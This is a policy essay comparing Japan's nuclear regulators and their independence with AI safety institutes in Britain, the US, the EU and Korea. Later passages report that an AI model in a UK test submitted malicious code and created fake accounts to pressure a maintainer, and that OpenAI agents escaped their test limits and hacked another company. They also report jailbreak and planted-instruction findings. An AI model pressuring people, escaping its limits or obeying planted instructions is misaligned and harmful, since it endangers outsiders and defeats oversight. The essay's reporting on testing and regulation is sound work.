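The comparison is imperfect because the NSC could only advise. Turtle Talk's *Eric Biber (Boalt) on the Dysfunctions of Multiple-Goal Agencies* (2008) summarises the legal scholar's argument about having one agency monitor another. Biber's example is the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which can determine that another agency's project might jeopardise an endangered species. Outside groups can then go to court to enforce the finding. Biber argues that such stringent monitoring may secure at least minimum attention to a neglected goal, but that it greatly increases costs such as litigation. The NSC could not stop a project in this way. Its failure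 shows that placing a safety body outside the promoting ministry is not enough to make it effective, but it does not show that NISA's place inside METI was harmless.

### Tsuruga 2, the first refusal

The NRA has the separation that NISA lacked and the powers that the NSC lacked. It used those powers against the operator of Tsuruga 2, a reactor on the Sea of Japan coast.

The 2013 safety standards prohibit reactor buildings and other important facilities above an active fault, meaning one that could move again. An NRA expert panel concluded in May 2013, and again in March 2015, that such a fault lay under the Tsuruga 2 reactor building, according to World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules*. The owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, disagreed, citing its own analysis, and applied for a restart in November 2015. Problems with the company's documents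 then held up the review for two years (S&P Global, 2024).

On 26 July 2024 the review team found that it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. The company wanted to revise its application, so the commissioners called in its president. After a public consultation, they refused permission on 13 November, according to Kamisawa's *Denial of Approval to Restart due to Active Fault*. AP reported that this was the first refusal under the 2013 standards and came while the government was trying to speed up restarts.

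One would hope to see an independent regulator issue a refusal that the government did not want, but it is harder to say that NISA would have decided differently. The commissioners had an explicit rule to apply, and the reactor had been idle for years, so refusing did not shut down a working plant. Their own experts had also made a finding before the company applied, so the commissioners did not depend on the company's account of the rock. They depended on the company much more at Hamaoka.

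### Hamaoka, where a whistleblower found the fraud

The Hamaoka plant, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, is in the area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough. Its owner, Chubu Electric Power, shut it down in 2011 at the government's request, then applied in February 2014 to restart the Unit 4 reactor and in June 2015 to restart Unit 3.

An applicant has to calculate the strongest shaking its plant might experience, because the rest of the seismic design depends on that figure. In September 2023, after nine years of review, the NRA accepted Chubu's figure of 1,200 gal, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The gal is a unit of acceleration, and this figure is somewhat more than the acceleration of gravity.

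Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. In fact, its employees first picked the wave they wanted, then chose the other 19 to make it look average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) describes the method, citing a report by a committee of outside lawyers. A reviewer would have needed to see the waves Chubu left out to detect the manipulation, because the chosen wave really was closest to the average of the 20. NEI Magazine reported that a contractor had selected favourable data from more than 1,000 results, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

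A whistleblower reported this to the NRA in February 2025 through the reporting system under the reactor regulation law, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026). The NRA questioned Chubu repeatedly from May. In December the company confirmed the fraud and the NRA suspended its review. Chubu disclosed the fraud publicly on 5 January 2026. In September the committee found misconduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments and lacked the documents to judge the other 17. Chubu's president and chairman resigned, and the company filed on 25 September to withdraw its applications, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart*.

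The NRA handled its informant better than METI's predecessor had handled the TEPCO whistleblower in 2000. Eleven months passed between the tip and the announcement, compared with nearly 26 months in the TEPCO case. The NRA kept the matter out of its usual published records, partly to protect the informant, whereas the ministry gave TEPCO the informant's name. But the NRA's decision to question Chubu also had a drawback, because once the questioning began, the company collected and rewrote data behind 69 of the 225 assessments, according to the NRA's secretariat.

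The fraud also began before the NRA's long review, so the length of that review cannot explain why it started. Chubu's managers had treated an early restart as a key business target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the permit, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). But the committee found that the falsification had begun by 2012 at the latest, before Chubu applied to the NRA. Kyodo's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) cites an unnamed source who traced it further back, to an earthquake in August 2009, when shaking at Unit 5 partly exceeded the reactor's design limits. If the source is right, Chubu began deceiving its regulator while NISA was in charge and continued under the NRA.

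There is no sign that the NRA knew about the manipulation and tolerated it, as NISA had tolerated TEPCO's delay, but it failed to check Chubu's work. At a parliamentary hearing on 24 November 2026, Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member, cited the committee's finding that Chubu's staff had feared, above all, a cross-check in which the NRA would run its own calculations. The NRA had not run any. According to Shimbun Akahata's *規制委が独自解析を* (2026), the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, answered that it was considering requiring companies to keep important data traceable but would not introduce cross-checks.

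Akahata is the newspaper of the Communist Party, which opposes nuclear power, but Tatsumi's point is a good one. Traceable records would make it harder to rewrite data afterwards, but the NRA would still depend on what the company chose to calculate. Cross-checking every figure would take many specialists and lengthen the reviews. The NRA could instead repeat the few calculations on which most of the design depends, or some chosen at random. The company would then have to worry about every figure, because it would not know which ones the NRA would recalculate.

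The NRA has responded severely since the fraud came out. Yamanaka publicly said he suspected a cover-up and malicious intent. According to Japanese media reports cited by Xinhua, the secretariat had put the case in the most serious of four categories by 1 December, and a penalty was expected before the end of the year. Chubu also had to answer to METI. It submitted a business improvement plan to the minister and announced sanctions against seven former executives on 26 November, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

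### What strict reviews cost

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's 54 reactors supplied about 30 percent of its electricity. All of them had stopped within 14 months of the accident. In late 2019, only 8 of the original 48 gigawatts were operating, according to *Governing nuclear safety in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (2020). Fifteen reactors have now restarted, and another 17 were under review when Chubu withdrew its applications to restart two of them, at Hamaoka, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). In September 2026, 11 reactors were running, 20 were offline and companies were dismantling more than 20.

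Review times vary widely. Sendai 1 was the first reactor to restart under the new standards, in August 2015, about two years after its owner applied. The NRA rejected the application for Tsuruga 2 nine years after it was filed. The Hamaoka review had lasted more than eleven years when the NRA suspended it.

While a reactor is idle, Japan has to burn more imported fuel or do without the electricity. Burning fossil fuels harms people through air pollution and climate change, and a regulator concerned only with reactor accidents does not have to weigh that harm. A review that keeps a sound reactor closed several years longer than necessary could do more harm than it prevents.

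Not all of the delay is the NRA's fault, however. Problems with the company's documents delayed the Tsuruga review by two years, and Chubu's review would have been wasted however quickly it was done, because the company's data were false. Restarts also depend on the courts and on the consent of local governments. The delay cannot be attributed entirely to separation either. A regulator inside METI would also have needed years to examine dozens of old plants if it had to apply the 2013 standards honestly, though METI would probably have pressed it to hurry.

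### Why Japan's record cannot settle the question

The NRA has been stricter than NISA, but the move out of METI was only one of many changes after the accident. Several of the others could also have made a regulator stricter:

| What else changed | How it could have made the regulator stricter |
|---|---|
| All reactors had stopped by May 2012 | The NRA only had to withhold permission, whereas NISA would have had to order a running plant to close |
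| New standards and back-fitting took effect in July 2013 | The NRA had legal grounds to reject an old reactor |
| The accident itself | Officials could no longer assume that a meltdown was impossible |
| The NRA took over the work of the NSC and later absorbed JNES | Reviewers and technical specialists worked for the body that made the decision |
| Commissioners began to meet in public | Outsiders could see a lenient decision being made |

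The first change may matter most. Before 2011, a NISA official who wanted to be strict had to argue for taking electricity away from the public and income from a company. After 2012, a company had to persuade the NRA to let it start earning again, so an official with the same doubts about a reactor would have found it much easier to say no.

Who leads a regulator also matters. *Governing nuclear safety in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident* attributes much of the NRA's strictness to its chairman's personality. If this is correct, the NRA might have been more lenient under a different chairman, even with the same law.

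The absence of another meltdown does not show that separation improved safety either. Japan had run commercial reactors for more than 40 years before its first meltdown, and far fewer reactors have run since, so a decade without a severe accident would have been likely even under a poor regulator. A better test of separation has to cover more agencies.

### Two American agencies that lost one of their missions

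The United States had separated nuclear regulation from promotion decades earlier. Its Atomic Energy Commission both developed and licensed nuclear power until Congress abolished the agency in 1974. Congress gave licensing and inspection to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975, and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

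In March 1979, one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator. This is not surprising, since the regulator was only four years old and had inherited much of its staff from the old agency. A law can divide an organisation immediately without changing how its people think.

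Brookings found longstanding problems at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2011 the commission got 90 percent of its funding from industry fees. In a 2002 agency survey, nearly half of its staff feared that raising a safety concern might harm their careers. Its inspector general found 24 cases in which plants had failed to report defects that could affect safety, and the commission had not penalised an operator for failing to report in eight years. Brookings still rated it above NISA, partly because it made better use of modern risk assessment. Separation may have contributed to this advantage, but the United States and Japan differ in too many other ways to be sure.

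The other American case is the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, promoted offshore oil and gas development, and collected the government's revenue from it. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig led to a spill of several million barrels of oil in the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later, the interior secretary announced that the agency's three missions conflicted and had to be divided. Revenue collection moved to a separate office that October, and a year later the department split the rest of the agency into a safety bureau and an energy bureau.

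All three successors stayed in the Department of the Interior, so the bureaus for drilling safety and offshore energy development still answered to the same secretary. Japan rejected a similar arrangement when it took nuclear regulation out of METI. The American reform might reduce the conflicts managers face in their daily work, but it leaves the secretary free to favour production when the two bureaus disagree.

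### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

In *Structured to Fail*, a Harvard dissertation, Carrigan (2012) looked beyond individual disasters to ask whether regulators with a second mission generally do worse. He used ratings of nearly every federal programme, made between 2002 and 2008 by President George W. Bush's White House budget office together with the agencies. From each rating, he took the part that measured whether the programme achieved its goals. He then averaged these scores within each agency, giving more weight to better-funded programmes. This gave 144 agencies, with 1,062 programmes between them, a score from 0 to 100.

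An agency counted as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as research or grants. The 38 mixed agencies averaged 47.9 points, while the other 106, which either only regulated or did not regulate at all, averaged 56.9. If the two groups performed equally well, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

Mixed agencies might have scored lower for some other reason, so Carrigan fitted the equation *p = mμ + dδ + ε*. Here *p* is an agency's score, *m* records whether it is mixed, *d* contains the other characteristics he allowed for, *μ* and *δ* are the effects of *m* and *d*, and *ε* is what remains unexplained. The estimated effect of mixing, *μ*, was about −9.5 points when he allowed for an agency's funding and political leaning, and almost the same when he allowed for funding and compared agencies within the same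 department. The standard errors imply a plausible range of about −2 to −17 points, so mixing probably lowers scores, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

Carrigan also found that mixed agencies did about equally badly on their regulatory programmes (49.0 points) and their other programmes (48.2). This fits poorly with the usual account of NISA, in which promotion crowds out safety, because mixed agencies should then do well at promotion and badly at regulation. He found that most other combinations of functions did no measurable harm. Carrigan thinks unclear goals explain at least part of the mixed agencies' poorer results, though the difference in government surveys is small. In those surveys, 29 percent of staff at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to their agency's goals, compared with 32 percent at other agencies.

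The ratings have obvious weaknesses. They measure whether an agency met its stated goals, which may have been modest, and don't directly measure disasters. Agencies with conservative leanings scored higher under a Republican president, and a large difference in political leaning moved the score by 11 points, more than mixing did. Only 11 of the 144 agencies did nothing but regulate. Carrigan also compared agencies during one period instead of following them through a split, so the results cannot show what happens to an agency after it loses a mission.

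The study also fits NISA less well than its subject suggests. Carrigan's mixed category covers any second purpose, whether or not it involves helping the companies the agency regulates. NISA had no second purpose of that kind, while J-AISI has one but does not regulate. His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), is closer to the problem at METI. It finds that agencies with more programmes do worse largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances toward the same people or organisations. A ministry that subsidises a company while inspecting it faces this conflict.

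Even so, Carrigan doubts that splitting an agency is always the right remedy, because two tasks with conflicting goals may still need close coordination. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, supervises large banks and also lends to banks in a crisis. Its leaders told Congress in 2010 that supervision gave them information they needed for lending in a crisis. If another agency supervised the banks, the Federal Reserve might learn too late that one was in trouble. Separating the tasks within a single agency can also reduce conflict, but it makes coordination harder too.

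Carrigan's other main doubt is about politics. After a detailed study of the Minerals Management Service, he concluded that political and public preferences can shape an agency's priorities as well as its internal structure. If voters and Congress want more oil, a separate safety bureau will face that pressure too, as will a separate nuclear regulator if the Japanese government wants its reactors restarted. Separation can stop a promoting ministry from adding to the pressure but cannot remove it.

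### Independence in law and in practice

A regulator is independent in law if a statute keeps ministers from giving it orders or dismissing its leaders for an unwelcome decision. It is independent in practice if it reaches decisions on its own judgement even when the government or a company would prefer a different answer. Legal independence is easy to verify by reading the statute, but assessing independence in practice requires years of decisions.

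At Tsuruga the NRA passed this test. At Hamaoka it made its own decision but based it on Chubu's numbers, a dependence that no statute about ministers can prevent. FoE Japan describes a similar problem at Takahama 1, an old reactor owned by Kansai Electric. Citing a group of citizens suing to close old reactors, it reports that the NRA judged the ageing of the reactor vessel without looking at the original test-piece data. The group also complains that the NRA repeatedly meets the industry's association but never critical experts or citizens' groups. These are opponents of the plants, and their slides date from after the Hamaoka scandal, but the scandal makes the complaint about unchecked data easier to believe.

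A regulator can also become less independent in practice while the law on appointments and dismissals stays the same. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on reactor lifetimes into a law that METI administers. FoE Japan lists this among several recent relaxations that favour the companies. Another gave them more time to build backup facilities against terrorist attacks, an extension the NRA had refused in 2019. The extension may have been reasonable if the original deadlines were unrealistic, so it does not by itself prove that the companies have gained influence.

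The number of refusals would be a poor measure of the NRA's independence. The NRA has issued only one in more than a decade, but that count excludes old reactors that some companies scrapped before a decision because upgrading them would have been too expensive. A more informative measure would be how often the NRA made a company change its design or its estimate of a hazard, and whether the NRA had found the problem itself.

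A safety body can be legally independent without being a separate organization. In 2010, the US Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau formally inside the Federal Reserve, but gave it a head appointed by the president and a mandate only to protect consumers. A safety body inside a ministry could have similar protection, as long as the ministry did not control its money or staff by other means.

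### A helpful condition

Separation from a promoting ministry is not sufficient for good safety work. The NSC was separate but left long power losses out of its guidelines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's enforcement stayed lax through decades of separation. The evidence does not show that separation is strictly necessary either. The best of Carrigan's mixed regulators scored 86.8, while agencies that only regulated averaged 63.3. An agency with two missions can therefore meet its goals. But the score does not measure how an agency behaves when a disaster is possible, so it is a weak reason to put a nuclear regulator back under METI.

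The evidence supports at most the claim that separation helps, and how much it helps depends on what is going wrong. It helps most when a ministry wants a project finished by a set date and the safety body could block it, as with the fuel plan of 2010. An independent NISA might still have missed the tsunami risk, but its managers would have had less reason to keep it off the agenda. Separation helps much less when a company supplies false data and nobody recalculates them. In that case, a few specialists with access to the raw data and permission to run their own tests would probably achieve more than moving the safety body to another ministry.

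## AI safety institutes in promoting ministries outside Japan

Britain, the United States, the European Union and South Korea have each put the testing of AI models under a department that also promotes the use of AI. Their safety bodies are young, but ministers have already rewritten the missions of two of them, so they are a better guide than J-AISI to how a host department uses its control. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together as technical government bodies with a safety mandate and no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office is different because it can enforce a law.

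The table gives the position in early December 2026, with older figures for staff and money dated.

| | Britain: AI Security Institute | United States: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | EU: AI Office | South Korea: AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Cabinet Office; until July 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | The standards agency NIST, in the Commerce Department | The European Commission's digital department | A state electronics research institute under the Ministry of Science and ICT |
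| Host's promotion duty | Using AI for growth and in public services | Helping American business grow and export | Funding European AI and encouraging its use | Supporting Korean AI developers |
| Legal basis | Government decision, 2023; no founding statute | Department's decision, 2023; no founding statute | Commission decision, 2024; powers under the EU's AI Act | Named in the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
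| Powers | None over developers | None; voluntary agreements | Demands for information, evaluations, recalls and fines, in the Commission's name | None; the ministry enforces the act |
| Staff | About 200, over 100 of them technical (2026) | About a dozen (2024) | More than 125 (2025) | About 30 planned (2024) |
| Money | About £100 million to start | $10 million (2024–25) | €46.5 million to set up | Paid through the research institute |
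| Who can change the mandate | The prime minister and ministers | The commerce secretary | The Commission for its organisation; the EU's legislators for its powers | The ministry for its tasks; parliament for the act |

In 2024 the British institute had far more money and staff than the American one, although both belonged to ministries that promote the industry. Such a ministry can evidently give a safety body ample resources or keep it very small.

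South Korea's arrangement is close to Japan's. The AI Basic Act makes the Ministry of Science and ICT responsible for both promoting and regulating AI, and says the minister may run a safety institute. The institute therefore has a legal basis that J-AISI lacks, but a minister who lost interest could leave it with little to do. In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by Korean companies, to build large national models with the help of state-funded computing power. The institute may therefore have to test models that its own ministry helped pay for, as J-AISI may have to test models from METI's GENIAC programme.

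### What a promoting ministry can offer

A promoting ministry has some advantages as a host. An institute that tests advanced models needs people whom AI companies also want, and a technology ministry has more practice than most in attracting them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit Britain's AI Security Institute with bringing top technical people into government for less than companies pay. According to the institute, its chief technology officer in June 2026 was a former head of OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, makes a similar argument that DSIT itself was a good idea, because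 the department could consider AI together with other new technologies and the infrastructure they need.

Companies may also trust a ministry more if it promotes their industry. Handing over an unreleased model is risky, and a developer will probably do it more readily for a ministry that wants it to succeed than for a prosecutor. In a parliamentary debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the British government said that the institute has early access because developers respect it. In the same answer, the government mentioned a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new kinds of chips. Buying from the industry gives the government another way to stay on good terms with it, besides testing models well.

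The host ministry can also bring a finding to the people who decide policy. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so she could take test results directly to the prime minister. At NISA, Kobayashi could not even raise the tsunami risk with the Nuclear Safety Commission. But Leung's second job covered growth as well as security. In the British Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister thanks her for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants data centres built.

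Supporters of this arrangement can also argue that a promoting ministry has little regulatory power to capture in a body that only evaluates, since other bodies make the rules. The British government has kept evaluation and rule-making separate. When it was asked in October 2025 whether it would give the institute binding regulatory functions, it answered by describing the institute's commitment to research, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

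This argument would be stronger if the other bodies had their own information. British regulators mostly deal with AI at the point of use, and no British law requires a developer to show anyone a model before releasing it, so the institute's tests may be the government's only independent evidence about a new model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) divides accountability into three conditions: someone can observe what the overseen party does, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. An evaluator provides only the observation, but the other two conditions depend on it. A ministry that decides what its institute tests, publishes or drops can therefore affect regulators it has no authority over.

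Some of these decisions are proper, because elected ministers are entitled to choose which risks to study with public money, and an institute guided only by its researchers' curiosity would also overlook some risks. The worry is that a minister will drop a subject or withhold a result because the findings would hurt an industry. Outsiders can usually see which subjects were chosen, but not why.

### Britain's narrower remit

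On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. His department's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), listed the institute's subjects as risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out bias and freedom of speech. The department hoped the institute would raise public confidence in AI and speed up its use across the economy. In the same release, it announced that another government unit had agreed with Anthropic to look for ways of using AI in public services. This made the department a possible customer of a company whose models its institute tested.

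Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, and Kyle's written statement, published by UK Parliament, said the new name better matched the priorities the team had always had. These statements are hard to reconcile with what the government promised when it announced the institute in November 2023, which was to explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said he was deeply concerned, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

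Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of solutions to bias and discrimination. The department was therefore still working on bias, but a scheme that supports solutions is a poor substitute for testers who can examine a model before its release.

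Kyle also wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing AI models, open or closed, wherever they came from. Historians of NISA have no comparable statement from a minister that he told a safety body what to examine. Kyle's instruction seems to have been a good one. The AI Security Institute has since compared the hacking abilities of leading open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones. It found that two recent Chinese open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

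Politics may explain Kyle's decision better than a wish to help AI companies. The subject he removed from the institute's work embarrasses them, but he kept the ones most likely to lead to calls for regulation. He also warned Onwurah that some dangers might come from the models themselves, not only from people misusing them. Days earlier in Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, had urged governments to be less afraid of AI's risks, and Fortune (2025) described Kyle's message as similar. Whatever his reason, Kyle did not ask parliament before removing the subject, and a later minister could remove cyberattacks in the same way.

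### A new host without a new law

The lack of a founding statute also made the institute easy to move. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT in his first week. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

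Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, listed deference to big American technology companies and to AI hype among DSIT's faults (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). The move took the institute out of DSIT, but the Burnham government's stated aim was to keep science and technology policy from becoming isolated in one department by spreading it across several, not to separate safety from promotion.

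The new host also promotes AI. Its AI Taskforce is meant to find opportunities for growth and for changing public services, and Leung, the institute's vice-chair, now advises the taskforce on security. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, belongs to both the Cabinet Office and the business department, which supports emerging industries. One minister is therefore still responsible for both the institute and helping AI companies, much as the American interior secretary was responsible for both offshore safety and energy development after the Deepwater Horizon reform. The move brought none of the protections that Japan gave the NRA's commissioners.

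Dunlop estimates that this kind of reorganisation can cost up to hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, and notes that the AI minister's responsibilities now fall in two departments instead of one. In June the institute had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ. By the end of November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, and its website still placed it in the abolished department, as the page for de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, shows. A separate agency with its own statute would have been less exposed to a new prime minister's plans for Whitehall.

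### Early access in 2026

The British institute relies on developers' goodwill for early access to models, and in September 2026 that goodwill was not enough. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access was restored after 17 days.

This counts against the claim that a friendly host secures access, because the institute was on good terms with the developers and a foreign government still interrupted its access. But the way access was restored supports keeping ministers close by. According to Japan Today, Narayan said that Britain had worked closely with the US government to keep access, and announced that the institute could also examine Gemini 4 Argon, a model that Google had not released because of safety concerns. A small independent commission would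 have had little to offer the White House. Ministers could presumably have negotiated on its behalf, though they might have tried less hard for a body they did not run.

In a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits in July and hacked another company. She also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Clifford did not work for the institute, and nothing in the letter suggests that Anthropic gained anything improper. But the case shows that Britain draws its AI advisers from a small circle, and a rule about the institute's host would not change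 that.

In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan said that the government will legislate where necessary. A law requiring developers to provide models to the institute would end its dependence on their goodwill. It would also give the institute's host ministry more reason to interfere, because the institute could then delay a release by demanding a model.

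### What the British institute has published

The institute has published at least one unwelcome result. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Narayan (2026) told parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the institute had stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It is now limiting internet access, monitoring its tests as they run and strengthening the barriers around the models.

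The incident embarrassed the institute, the minister responsible for it and Anthropic, with which the government had an agreement. Its publication is therefore fairly good evidence that the institute can report bad news from inside a promoting ministry. But silence would have been risky, because the code had already reached an outsider who could have spoken about it. A fault that stayed inside the laboratory would be a harder test of the institute's openness.

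The letter de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 is more alarming but weaker evidence. They wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and said he wanted an international agreement on AI when Britain hosts the G-20 summit in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office published the text as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) about ten minutes after its press release on his remarks.

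The letter would have been inconvenient for anyone who had promised voters easy growth from AI, but Burnham used it to argue for an agreement. His use of it shows that the institute has influence, which is one of the advantages that supporters of housing it in a ministry expect, but not that the institute can contradict that ministry. If the government spends 2027 arguing for international controls, ministers may be slow to publish a reassuring result, and observers who look only for suppressed warnings would miss this kind of pressure.

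The institute can do no more than publish its findings. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons in May 2026 that the institute's pre-release analysis of AI models had not prevented Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked about mandatory vetting. Even if the institute's testers had foreseen the problem, they could not have stopped the release.

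Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute do more for British business by helping domestic companies that test and certify AI, an industry that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute could set requirements for government contracts, and British companies would benefit from knowing its open-source testing software, Inspect, which institutes abroad already use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that this would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate. It would also give the institute the same problem as J-AISI, because an evaluator that wants its country's testing industry to win contracts has a reason to avoid criticising that industry's tests, even though careless work would do the most damage there.

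### The American institute becomes CAISI

The American institute's mission changed more than the British one's. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that for too long people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

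According to the Commerce Department's announcement, CAISI would be the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. It would keep making voluntary agreements with developers and would test for demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. This resembles Kyle's list, but the department also told CAISI to assess the state of international competition in AI and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Lutnick thus put his institute on the American side of a commercial contest, whereas Kyle had only removed a subject from his institute's work.

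In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues wondered whether a second wave of institutes would put more weight on innovation, which they thought might appeal to developing countries. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute, one of the original institutes, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

CAISI's publications since then fit its new mission. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted for them to encounter. Lutnick concluded that American AI dominates. The measurement may be correct, and users of DeepSeek's models needed to know about it. But a department that promotes exports would also want to publish this result, so its publication is little evidence of whether CAISI is independent.

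A fairer test is how the institute treats American products that do badly. In November 2024, before it was renamed CAISI, it published a joint evaluation with its British counterpart of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most cases. CAISI still looks for such faults. In 2025 it found weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them and described the work in September. This is how responsible disclosure should work, and it counts against any claim that CAISI has become a marketing office. But the public learned about the flaws after they were fixed, and much of the account came from OpenAI, whereas CAISI published its own long report comparing DeepSeek's models with their American rivals.

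The administration has been more direct about dropping subjects. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the Commerce Department to have NIST remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Companies that follow the revised framework will have less reason to look for those harms, even though nobody had to alter a measurement. An evaluator without powers can therefore still be worth influencing, contrary to the argument that such a body has little worth capturing.

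The White House, not the Commerce Department, issued the order and made the September 2026 request to keep new models from British testers. Moving CAISI out of Commerce would not have protected it from either. American presidents can direct most executive agencies, so only an agency that Congress had made independent would have had some grounds to refuse, and the courts have been narrowing those grounds.

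### Three proposals for a regulator in Commerce

The Commerce Department may soon have much more than an evaluator. By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. All would create a regulator in Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

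- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

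Under any of these bills, the argument that a promoter has little power to capture would no longer apply. In 1974, Congress took nuclear licensing away from an agency that promoted nuclear power. It would now be giving power over AI models to a department whose job is to help American companies sell their products. The MONITOR Act would put the regulator in a position closest to NISA's, because a developer could not release a model without its approval. Each week of delay would cost a company money and might give a Chinese rival time to catch up, and the secretary would hear complaints about both.

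The FRONTIER Act is weak in a different way, because its regulator would have no binding standard to apply when it blocks a model. At Tsuruga 2 the NRA had an explicit rule. Without one, a regulator has to defend its own judgement that the model is too dangerous, which a secretary can dispute more easily than a breach of a rule. The SAFE AI Act deals best with the problem at Hamaoka, where the NRA saw only the calculations that the company chose to show it, because evaluators who work inside a company can see how it produced its results. But they may also come to share its view of the risks, so they would need to change companies from time to time.

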